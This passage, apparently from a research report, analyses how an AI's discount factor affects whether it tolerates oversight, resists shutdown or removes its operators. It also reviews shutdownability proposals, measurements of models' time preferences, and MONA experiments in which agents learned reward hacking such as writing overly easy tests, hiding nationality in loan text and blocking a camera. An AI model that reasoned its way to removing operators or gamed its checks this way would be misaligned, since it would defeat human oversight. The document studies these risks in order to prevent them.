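Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a lack of preference that doesn't need such exact balancing. The agent has preferences between possible lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. A life's length is the number of steps before shutdown, and when the agent lacks a preference, it chooses at random between the options.

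Thornley explains this with ice cream. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though you always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Preferences like these are incomplete, so the Third Theorem doesn't apply to them. In Thornley's proposal, no improvement, however large, can make the agent prefer a longer life to a shorter one.

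Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time. Suppose an agent makes 5 paperclips if its operators shut it down after two steps and 100 if they let it run for ten, and each outcome is equally likely. By giving up one paperclip, it can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 1 percent. An ordinary agent interferes, because doing so raises its expected number of paperclips from 52.5 to about 98. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each length of time. Interfering would leave it with 4 paperclips instead of 5 if it runs for two steps, and 99 instead of 100 if it runs for ten, so it doesn't interfere.

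This remedy holds up best as γ approaches 1, because a higher γ changes how the agent ranks lives of the same length but can't create a preference between different lengths. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* points out that designers can still use γ to make such an agent finish its tasks sooner.

The protection covers only shutdown, but operators can reduce the agent's utility in other ways. Suppose their delays and checks reduce it by one unit per step, and the agent considers a life of 100 steps. Removing them would gain it 10 units of discounted utility at γ = 0.9 and about 63 at γ = 0.99, even though the length of its life stays the same. A patient agent that doesn't mind shutdown could therefore still remove its operators to avoid the delays and checks. It might also disable the button as a side effect of something useful, since it avoids interfering with the button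 only when doing so would lower its utility.

The agent also might not keep its incomplete preferences. Someone could offer it pistachio in exchange for mint with chips, then plain mint in exchange for the pistachio. It has no preference against either trade, but if it accepts both, it ends up with something worse than it started with. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such agents will tend to make advance commitments that complete their preferences. If so, patience could make the problem worse, because a patient agent gives more weight to future trades.

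Petersen disputes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, with theorems meant to show that incomplete preferences need not lead an agent into such losses. Thornley answers more simply that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint once it has given up the chips. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past choices affect present ones in this way. A designer needs only that the agent can do it, though training would have to make it do so reliably.

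### The price of ignoring survival

In 2026, Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid. They rewarded the agents less for repeatedly choosing games of the same length, so the agents learned to vary the length at random. Thorstad objects that such an agent, with no preference for a longer life, can perform arbitrarily badly.

In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins. The agent Thorstad calls neutral chooses the short game half the time, however many coins the long game offers. If an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. Adding coins to the long game increases this difference without limit.

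The experiment's measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each game only with the best possible result for a game of that length. Thorstad says Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem. He calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and doubts that designers should accept it without better evidence that AIs would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

With two possible game lengths, the neutral agent still collects at least half as many coins as the ordinary agent. The share can fall much further when there are more lengths. If the agent chooses among ten lengths with equal probability and only the longest game reaches the coins, it collects about a tenth of them. Raising γ doesn't help, because the agent's choice of length remains random.

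The objection is most serious when the agent itself decides how long to run. If its operators decide, they can leave it on until it has finished, and its preferences within that time still give it a reason to work well. The drawback is therefore greatest for an AI that must keep itself running on a long project without supervision, which is also the kind of project for which a designer would most want a patient agent.

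### Charging for each request

None of these remedies specifies how often an agent should ask for help. Operators need some requests to have a chance to correct the agent, but constant requests would exhaust them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) addresses this by penalizing the agent for asking.

At each step, the AI either acts on its own or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can correct or stop the AI only if the AI asks and the human oversees it. The model therefore covers situations where people can't force the AI to accept correction.

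The main result is that if the AI gains by acting on its own instead of asking at some point, the human doesn't lose. This requires the game to have a potential function, a single score that rises by exactly as much as either player gains from changing only their own behavior. It also requires that the human get no separate benefit from being asked. When the AI gains by not asking, the score rises by the same amount. The human's value changes by that rise plus any private effect of not being asked, which can't be negative under the second condition.

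Designers can meet both conditions by giving the AI and the human the same reward. In one experiment by Overman and Bayati, an AI learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers added lava. The shared reward fell by 50 units for an unsafe action, by 0.1 when the AI asked and by 0.1 when the human oversaw. Asking and overseeing together are worthwhile if the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4 percent, assuming that they always prevent it and ignoring later effects. The simulated human could only choose a random action that avoided immediate danger, yet training reduced the rate of unsafe moves from about 15 percent to zero. By the end, both players intervened on about 28 percent of steps.

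In a second experiment, language models played both roles in 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and payment services. After training, the AI asked at 99.4 percent of risky points and 3.9 percent of safe ones. This shows that two models can learn when asking is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about real operators, who may be slower or less consistent. It is also weaker evidence about an AI with its own goals, because both models trained on the same reward.

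The main result holds for every γ below 1 if its conditions hold exactly and both players discount at the same rate. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by up to κ per step, Overman and Bayati prove only that the human loses no more than 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI gains by not asking. With κ = 0.05, half the penalty for asking, that limit is 2 units at γ = 0.9, 20 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.999, which is four times the penalty for an unsafe action. The actual loss could be much smaller, but as γ approaches 1 the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful unless the AI's reward matches the human's almost perfectly.

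## When patience leads to tolerance and when to removal

Salib and Goldstein expect a patient AI to keep the peace for the sake of future trade, while the patient agent in Saklakov's model removes its operators. Both can be right, because a higher discount factor shifts weight from early rewards to late ones and so favors whichever option yields the most reward in the long run. That could be tolerance or removal, depending on how much reward the agent would get with its operators and without them.

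### Three options

Suppose the agent facing ten inspections can also remove its operators. If it tolerates them, it loses one unit per step for ten steps and then gains three per step. If it leaves, it gains and loses nothing. If it removes them, it loses 50 units once and gains 3.2 per step from the next step on, slightly more than it would eventually earn under them. It makes one irreversible choice at the start. These numbers are only illustrative.

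Tolerating is worth (4γ¹⁰ − 1)/(1 − γ), and removal is worth 3.2γ/(1 − γ) − 50.

| Discount factor | Half-life (steps) | Leave | Tolerate | Remove | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 0 | −2.9 | −37.2 | Leave |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0 | 3.9 | −21.2 | Tolerate |
| 0.98 | 34 | 0 | 113.4 | 106.8 | Tolerate |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0 | 261.8 | 266.8 | Remove |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0 | 2,960.2 | 3,146.8 | Remove |

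The agent leaves if its discount factor γ is below 0.871, tolerates its operators up to about 0.987, and removes them above that. These thresholds correspond to half-lives of 5 and 53 steps.

The upper threshold is high because removal takes a long time to outperform tolerance. Without discounting, the tolerant agent has lost 10 units after ten steps, while the agent that removed its operators has lost 21.2. The second agent then closes the gap by only 0.2 units per step, so it needs another 56 steps to catch up.

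If removal yields 2.8 units per step instead of 3.2, it never catches up with tolerance. The agent then tolerates its operators at every discount factor above 0.871.

Greater patience can even lead an agent to tolerate operators it would otherwise remove. Suppose removing them loses the agent only 5 units and yields 2.8 units per step. After ten steps, an agent that removed its operators is 30.2 units ahead of one that tolerated them, because it has skipped the inspections. Its lead then shrinks by 0.2 units per step and disappears after another 151 steps. With these payoffs, the agent leaves if its discount factor γ is below 0.641, removes its operators if γ is between 0.641 and about 0.994, and tolerates them if γ is higher. A designer who lowered γ from 0.999 to 0.95 as a precaution would therefore cause a tolerant agent to remove its operators.

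The timing of the choice matters too. In the case where removal loses the agent 50 units and then yields 3.2 per step, the threshold for removal is higher if the agent can't remove its operators until it has finished the inspections. By then it already earns three units per step, so removal would gain it only 0.2 more per step, and the threshold rises from 0.987 to about 0.996. An agent with γ = 0.99 would remove its operators at the start but not after the tenth inspection, so in this example the operators are in the most danger while the agent still has the burden of the inspections ahead of it.

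### Why the long run decides

The mathematician David Blackwell proved the general result behind these examples in 1962. It applies to decision problems with finitely many situations and actions, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. At least one policy is best for every discount factor close enough to 1, and that policy also earns the highest average reward per step in the long run. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) explains and extends this result.

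The proof relies on the fact that a policy's discounted value is always a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless the policies are always equally good, their ranking can switch only a finite number of times as γ rises. Above the last switch, it never changes again. In the first example, tolerating and removing are equally good when

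53.2γ − 49 − 4γ¹⁰ = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.987, so every agent more patient than that makes the same choice.

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite problem has such a point, which they call the Blackwell discount factor. It can be extremely close to 1. If removal yields 3.01 units per step instead of 3.2, the agent doesn't switch to removal until γ reaches about 0.9992, a half-life of roughly 900 steps. We therefore can't predict what a moderately patient agent will do just from knowing which option is better in the long run.

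If two options have the same long-run average, earlier rewards break the tie. Suppose removal yields exactly three units per step. A very patient agent then removes its operators only if it loses less than 37 units in doing so, the amount it would gain over the first ten steps by avoiding the inspections and earning its reward sooner.

### More patient agents quit later

*Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems* (Quah and Strulovici, 2010) considers an agent that receives a stream of gains and losses, can stop whenever it likes, and gets a final payoff when it does. The paper proves that a more patient agent stops no earlier than a less patient one, which seems to favor patience. One agent counts as more patient than another if the ratio of its discount weights to the other's rises with delay. The result holds for any pattern of gains and losses, including random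 ones, and doesn't require exponential discounting.

An agent that can stop without penalty continues only while it expects its remaining payoffs to be worth at least zero in total. Later gains must therefore make up for any losses still to come, and a more patient agent gives those gains relatively more weight.

The theorem requires that both agents be free to stop at any time and face the same final payoff, which must never be negative. Leaving meets these conditions because it is worth zero to every agent. If leaving is the only alternative, a more patient agent will tolerate its operators for at least as long as a less patient one.

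Removal is different because it replaces one stream of rewards with another, and the value of the new stream depends on the agent's patience. In the first example, removal is worth −21.2 units at γ = 0.9 and 266.8 at γ = 0.99. Patience raises the value of both ending the relationship and continuing it, so the theorem doesn't determine which rises more.

Quah and Strulovici also consider a negative final payoff, using the example of a chore that gets worse the longer the agent puts it off. If the chore gets 5 percent worse per step, an agent with a discount rate of 2 percent does it immediately, while one with a rate of 10 percent delays as long as it can. Similarly, if an AI expected to have to fight its operators eventually, and their defenses were improving quickly, it would have more reason to start early if it were patient than if it were impatient.

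Another exception arises when the agent controls the project's pace. In a second example, the agent can move slowly through an opening stage and earn a little, or hurry through it at a small loss to reach a more rewarding stage, after which stopping is best. A patient agent hurries, so it finishes sooner. An AI might likewise work harder to get through its inspections, so an early end to a relationship doesn't always mean the agent was impatient.

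The result can also fail when the discount factor is uncertain. For example, a project might cost 1 unit now and 2 at the next step, then bring a gain of 21 or a loss of 4 with equal probability. An agent whose weights halve at each step values the project at +0.125 and accepts it. A second agent has the same weights, except that it gives the final loss a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/4. It is never less patient than the first agent, but it values the project at −0.375 and refuses.

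Operators could create this pattern by accident, because a lower shutdown risk raises an agent's effective discount factor. If operators promised to keep an agent running only when a project went badly, the agent would give more weight to the bad outcome.

### When one victory lasts

Economists who study war and lawsuits have found another case in which patience favors removal. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that caring more about the future can make cooperation less efficient. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, found that caring more about the future makes open conflict more likely when the two sides can't make binding long-term agreements about their weapons or other means of enforcement, and a fight changes their future strength in a way a settlement doesn't.

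McBride and Skaperdas tested this with 72 people in a laboratory. In each game, two players competed for a prize of 100 points per round, and each spent 30 points to maintain their position. If both chose to split the prize, each kept 20 points per round. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 points of the prize and the winner was picked at random. The winner gained 40 points in the first round and the loser lost 30. In any later rounds, the winner received the whole 100 without spending any more points, and the loser got nothing.

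The game continued after each round with probability δ, which has the same effect as a discount factor. Splitting is worth 20/(1 − δ). A fight is worth 5 points on average in the first round and 50 in each later one, for a total of 5 + 50δ/(1 − δ). Fighting is therefore better on average if δ is above 1/3.

Players fought more often when δ was 0.5 or 0.75 than when it was zero. About 54 percent fought more often at both higher values than at zero, as the theory predicts, while 7 percent never fought. Across all sessions, players fought about equally often at 0.5 and 0.75. The experiment shows that many people respond to this incentive when it exists, but not how often real disputes create it.

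In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience supports cooperation because a betrayed player can retaliate. Here the loser is too weak to retaliate, so the two results don't conflict.

Patience favors fighting in this game because keeping the peace uses up many points. If maintaining a position took no points, splitting would bring each player 50 points per round, and a fight would never be worthwhile on average. If it took 1 point instead of 30, fighting would be better only above δ = 0.94. If the same reasoning applies to an AI and its operators, oversight that used fewer resources could make both sides less inclined to seek a final victory. The operators' patience matters too, since they could also gain by ending the contest permanently.

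### A nuisance and a risk of being ended

An agent's operators may reduce its reward at every step or end its rewards altogether. The two can look similar to a short-sighted agent but affect a patient one very differently.

Suppose the agent gets r units of utility per step and oversight takes a tenth of that. Tolerating its operators is worth 0.9r/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The value of removing them also grows without limit, so a very patient agent chooses the option that yields more utility per step. It keeps the operators if they contribute more than a tenth of its output.

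A constant shutdown risk p, by contrast, keeps the value of tolerating the operators below r/p in Saklakov's model, while the value of a secure future grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. A sufficiently patient agent will therefore remove the operators, however large the one-off loss from doing so.

Saklakov's agent earns as much alone as it did under its operators. Suppose instead that losing them costs it a fraction f of its output. If removal costs nothing else and always succeeds, the agent tolerates its operators when

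1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) > (1 − f)γ/(1 − γ)

In terms of the discount rate ρ, this becomes

**f > (p − ρ²)/(p + ρ)**

At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the agent tolerates its operators only if losing them would reduce its output by more than about 49 percent. The next table compares this case with oversight that takes a tenth of the agent's output but never shuts it down.

| Discount factor | Loss needed for tolerance: oversight takes 10% of output | Loss needed for tolerance: 1% shutdown risk per step |
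|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 49% |
| 0.999 | 9.9% | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 10% | 99% |

However large the partial loss of output from working alone, an agent with γ close enough to 1 would accept it to avoid a constant risk of shutdown. Even if it could produce only a hundredth as much alone, a sufficiently patient agent would prefer producing that amount forever to producing more under that risk.

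Lowering the risk of shutdown favors tolerance at any given discount factor. At γ = 0.999, cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.01 percent reduces the required loss from 91 percent to 9 percent. But an even more patient agent would still remove its operators, because even a small constant risk makes eventual shutdown almost certain.

The result changes if the risk eventually stops. Suppose the operators might switch the agent off with a probability of 1 percent on each of the first ten steps and never afterwards. The agent then has a 9.6 percent chance of being shut down in total. However patient it is, it will tolerate its operators if losing them would reduce its output by more than 9.6 percent. A very patient agent could therefore tolerate a probation period with a credible end more readily than a permanent risk, even if the permanent risk were much smaller at each step. But the operators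 must give up the option of shutting the agent down later.

### How replaceable the operators are

For a real system, f depends on how well the AI could manage without its operators. In an essay from January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a "self-sufficient" AI population, which could keep making copies of itself even if every person died. It would need to run power plants, repair its machines, mine raw materials and make chips. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would destroy themselves too, so f would be 100 percent and no discount factor would make removal worthwhile.

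In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about when this protection might end. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Lee points out that robots lack the touch and durability of human hands, and that someone must be at a particular mine or telephone pole when a machine fails. Much of what it takes to make chips is also known only to experienced workers. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on that work, and that more capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks robots' limited intelligence is probably a bigger obstacle than their bodies.

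The difference matters most for a patient agent. An AI whose discounting has a half-life of a year would give little weight to independence from people, whether it came in ten years or fifty. With a half-life of a century, it would give considerable weight to both, so needing people today might only lead it to wait before removing them.

Cotra notes that AIs might take over the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Suppose people do half the work an AI depends on, but the AI could still get four fifths of that work from them after taking control. Then f is 10 percent instead of 50. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent shutdown risk, the AI would tolerate its operators at the higher value but remove them at the lower one.

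*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines what people could do in that position. In its model, a misaligned AI that is stronger than people decides whether to trade with them or steal from them. People can threaten to produce only enough to survive, which would leave little to steal. A patient AI does better by paying them in advance for goods it would otherwise have taken. The paper compares the AI to a rational autocrat who takes only some of what people make. Patience protects people's livelihoods in this model, but it doesn't give them the power to correct the AI or switch it off.

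### The cost and chance of success

Shulman's inequality takes account of the chance of success and how bad failure would be. In a 2025 essay on AI power-seeking, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also considers what the AI would have to do to gain power, and whether its time horizon is long enough both to gain that power and to use it.

In the inspection example, even a small chance of failure can deter a patient agent. Suppose removal reduces the agent's utility by 50 units and yields 3.2 per step if it succeeds, but the agent gets nothing after a failure. At γ = 0.99, the agent will try only if its chance of success is at least 98.4 percent. As γ approaches 1, the required chance falls only to 3/3.2, or 93.75 percent, because the agent already has a good and secure income under its operators. Under a constant 1 percent shutdown risk, by contrast, an agent with γ = 0.9999 would attempt removal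 without that initial loss even if its chance of success were only about 1 percent.

Carlsmith says that much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes an AI that could take over easily and in many different ways. The prospect of failure would hardly affect such an AI's decision to try, and it could probably find a method that avoids anything it dislikes doing. With weaker systems, designers can still change what the AI wants or which options it has, and so influence whether it tries to take over.

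### Whether shutdown is permanent

An agent loses less from a shutdown if its operators later reverse it. Suppose they switch the agent off with probability p on each step that it runs, and switch it back on with probability q on each step that it is off. In the long run, it runs for a fraction q/(p + q) of the time. With p = 1 percent and an average of ten steps before a restart, it runs about 91 percent of the time. As γ approaches 1, the agent tolerates its operators if losing them would reduce its output by more than 9 percent. That threshold would be 50 percent if restarts took a hundred steps on average, and 100 percent if they never happened.

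Some developers already keep the option of restarting a model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

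Preserving the weights makes q possible but doesn't determine its value. The agent's goal also matters. An agent whose goal was to finish a particular project would gain nothing from a restart after the project had failed, but it might lose little by being switched off if another system took over the work. Retraining could be worse for it than a long shutdown, because the retrained system might keep running but never pursue the project again.

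## Whether a short-sighted AI can be trained and still be useful

The calculations so far take the agent's discount factor as given, but developers of today's AI systems can't set it directly. They choose a training method and have to infer the resulting agent's preferences from its behavior. A designer who wants a short-sighted AI therefore needs to know whether training can produce one and whether it would still be useful.

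### Does the training discount become a preference?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high reward. The discount factor used in training sets how much credit an early action gets for a later reward. This affects what the agent learns to do, but it doesn't give the finished agent a rule for weighing rewards the same way.

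Suppose developers train an agent at γ = 0.8 on inspections of up to six rounds, the most that such a discounter would accept in exchange for its tools. Accepting is then always the right choice. An agent with any discount factor above 0.794 would accept every time, and so would one that had simply formed a habit of accepting. The developers can't tell these agents apart until they ask for ten rounds, when the agent with γ = 0.8 leaves and the one with the habit stays.

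This is a case of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this as an agent still acting capably in a new environment but appearing to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents gained a point for each apple they collected and lost one whenever a monster caught them. They could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. Agents that trained only on short episodes always had monsters nearby, so they learned to collect shields and kept doing so after the monsters had gone. Agents that trained on episodes of 100 steps encountered situations without monsters and learned to switch to apples. The short episodes taught the first agents the wrong goal but didn't make them care more about the near future.

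A training discount can also have a much narrower effect than impatience. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained four language models on mathematics problems. At γ = 1, the reward depended only on correctness, while a lower γ gave more reward to shorter correct solutions. On average, the models trained with a lower γ were just as accurate and wrote shorter answers. Their brevity is no evidence that they would prefer a small favor from their operators today to a large one next month.

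### Long-term thinking as a means

Some people who study AI safety doubt that training would produce an agent that is both capable and short-sighted. They argue that achieving a goal takes much the same thinking whether the result arrives in a minute or in a year. Nobody knows how to train that thinking without also producing some concern for later consequences, so most of the capable agents that training could produce would have long-term goals. On this view, an AI that always chose one paperclip now over a hundred in a minute is possible, but training would be unlikely to produce it.

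A short-sighted AI could still be useful, because an agent can think about the distant future without caring about it. An AI that advises people on their pensions has to reason about the next forty years, but it might do so only to earn a good rating today. Training on a short-range task can also produce longer-range abilities. In their basic training, language models learn to predict only the next word or part of a word, yet they write coherent essays.

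*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides some evidence that language models value things as means. It tested models on 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that led to a good or a bad outcome with different probabilities, such as a 70 or a 20 percent chance of the good one. Larger models' preferences between the situations more closely matched the likely outcomes. The match disappeared when the probabilities were replaced with unrealistic ones. Both sides expect this kind of reasoning from a capable agent, so the result doesn't settle whether the agent cares about distant outcomes for their own sake.

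### Measuring how models discount

Researchers have tried to measure time preferences more directly by asking models to choose between sums of money. *Utility Engineering* offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the multiple M of $1,000 at which a model was indifferent, and took 1/M as the weight the model gave to later money. For example, a model indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in two years would give money two years away a weight of one half.

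The discount weights for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely followed a hyperbola, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size and the exponential fit worsened, although the researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. *Utility Engineering* concludes that the larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve alone doesn't establish that, because a hyperbola can be steep. But it suggests a different problem for operators, since a hyperbolic agent may agree to an inspection far in advance and then refuse it when the time comes.

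Estimates of how steeply models discount have changed greatly. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT's discount rates were notably higher than those in studies of people, and they varied with the language of the question. All the models in *LLM economicus?* (2024) also discounted more steeply than people. But *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found rates three to eight times lower than people's on a standard 27-question questionnaire. On the questionnaire's hyperbolic scale, money loses half its present value to a typical person when it is delayed by about 77 days, while for the models this took more than 200 days.

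*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers raised the larger sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half the trials. They then found the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices. A reliability score of 1 in the table would mean that the choices matched that rate perfectly.

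| Model | Implied yearly rate | Equivalent half-life | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 18 years | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 14 years | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 13 years | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 6 years | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 6 years | 0.80 |

Newer models tended to be more consistent, and telling six of them the user's name hardly changed their rates.

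These half-lives may not measure the models' own patience, though all the models would be patient if they did. The question concerned someone else's money, which can earn interest. An adviser with no time preference should still choose $100 today over $102 next year if the user could earn 5 percent at a bank. A rate near 5 percent may therefore reflect what a model has learned about interest rates.

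*Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok, 2025) also supports this reading. It asked seven models how much money in one year, and how much in ten, would be worth the same as $100 today. The median answers were $105 and $259. The second figure looks calculated, because $100 grows to almost exactly that amount in ten years at 10 percent. It is also inconsistent with the first answer, which implies a rate of 5 percent.

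Some models don't discount coherently. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, did not respond to longer delays and larger premiums as normal discounting would require. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models could account for a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and set a deadline between one and five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

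### From stated choices to behavior

A model can say it would wait five years for $150 without having to wait. An AI with a discounting half-life of one second could give the same answer, because any reward for answering well arrives at once. Stated choices therefore can't show whether an agent would actually give up something now for a later benefit.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) came closer by making a model choose repeatedly. It adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. In 19,200 runs, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could eat at any of about twenty steps for one point, or wait until the end for two. An exponential discounter would wait only if its half-life were longer than the delay, which requires a γ of at least about 0.97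 per step.

About 76 percent of the agents waited until the end, and 12.5 percent ate at the first step. The other 12 percent or so began by waiting and then gave up, which a time-consistent agent wouldn't do. Random variation in the model's answers might explain some of these reversals, and seeing what other agents did also made agents more likely to eat.

The agents' assigned characters had a far larger effect. At any step, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult. Nearly all the agents waited when they were assigned neither an age nor an appetite for sweets. The same model can therefore appear patient or impatient depending on its instructions. Similarly, *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt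 emphasized the future.

Studies of other preferences give further reasons for caution. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in detailed dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two was about 0.2 when it had to choose in both settings and about 0.7 when it could decline to rank values in the abstract. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models chose their own highest-rated outcome in just over 60 percent of open-ended questions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found, in a simple grid world, that even an agent with the right information may not act on it.

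Researchers could build a better test from the inspection example by making an agent give up real reward in each round and increasing the number of rounds until it left. If it accepted six rounds but refused seven for the same tools, its discount factor would be between 0.79 and 0.82. They would have to repeat the test with different tasks and instructions to find out whether that range reflected the agent itself or just the prompt.

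Developers might also be able to change a model's time preference after training. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this in Qwen3-4B by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answered. This made the odds of it choosing a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times higher, and the opposite pattern made it favor the short term. Stronger changes made its writing worse. The result covers only one small model's answers, which is far from a reliable way to control how an agent treats its operators.

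### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Developers may not need to measure an agent's patience if they can keep training from rewarding long plans that people don't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the authors work at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions that lead to a high discounted sum of rewards. MONA favors the action with the highest value of

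**rᴵ + rᴬ**

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later. This is equivalent to training at γ = 0, with the overseer supplying the foresight. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its actual results.

Suppose that while the coding agent spends two weeks rebuilding a faulty program, users' complaints lower its immediate reward by one unit per day, and a senior engineer rates each day's work by its expected long-term value. Under MONA, even an agent with no patience of its own learns to do the rebuild if the engineer rates a day of it, on average, more than one unit above a day of quick repairs. If the engineer sees no point in the rebuild, the agent learns not to do it, even if it would have earned excellent ratings later.

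Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary training in three environments. In each, an agent could get a high reward by a plan its designers didn't want, and the plan needed more than one step:

- **Writing tests for its own code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent scored lower on the measured reward and higher on those tests.
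- **Deciding on loans.** A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an identical Welsh applicant's. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.
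- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** An agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ended the game. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original team's published data on a neural-network version of the camera task. Ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 percent of the time and the intended behavior 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the figures were zero and 99.9 percent. The code Heath used keeps the discount factor γ at 1 and makes training short-sighted by dividing each game into short pieces, so a designer who looked only at γ would think the agent was perfectly patient.

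Even when MONA works as intended, it doesn't prevent an agent from cheating in a single step, such as by misleading the overseer about the current action. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that it removes a training incentive but doesn't guarantee what the agent will want. If the model's character already favors a long-term plan, the model may pursue that plan anyway.

Another drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players at first took for a mistake. Suppose a familiar strategy is worth 10 units to the operators, while ordinary training would find a surprising one that scores 15. The operators gain 15 units if the surprising strategy is as good as it looks, but lose 20 if it's a hidden form of cheating. They do better with the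 familiar strategy if the chance of cheating is above one in seven. Farquhar and colleagues thought the risk of such cheating was too low to recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

### Where the foresight comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, roughly from safest to least safe:

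| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts the result of finishing the task personally | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues | Rules out plans the overseer can't see the point of |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may favor cheating without telling the overseer |
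| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or for real | The AI may steer the overseer into completing the cheating |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | Rewards most of the cheating that ordinary training would |
| Lets the AI finish the task for real | Same as ordinary training |

The protection can easily disappear, as it did in the loan task when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a separate, unchanging copy of the model. The agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. It no longer needed to cooperate with its later self, because the copy responded to the same hints.

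People can't judge every action in a large training run, so developers would probably train another model to predict their approval. Heath tried this in the camera task. The best version never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, which probably explains much of the shortfall. The experiment doesn't show whether an approval model would still prevent cheating once the agent became competent.

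### Assistants that consider the whole conversation

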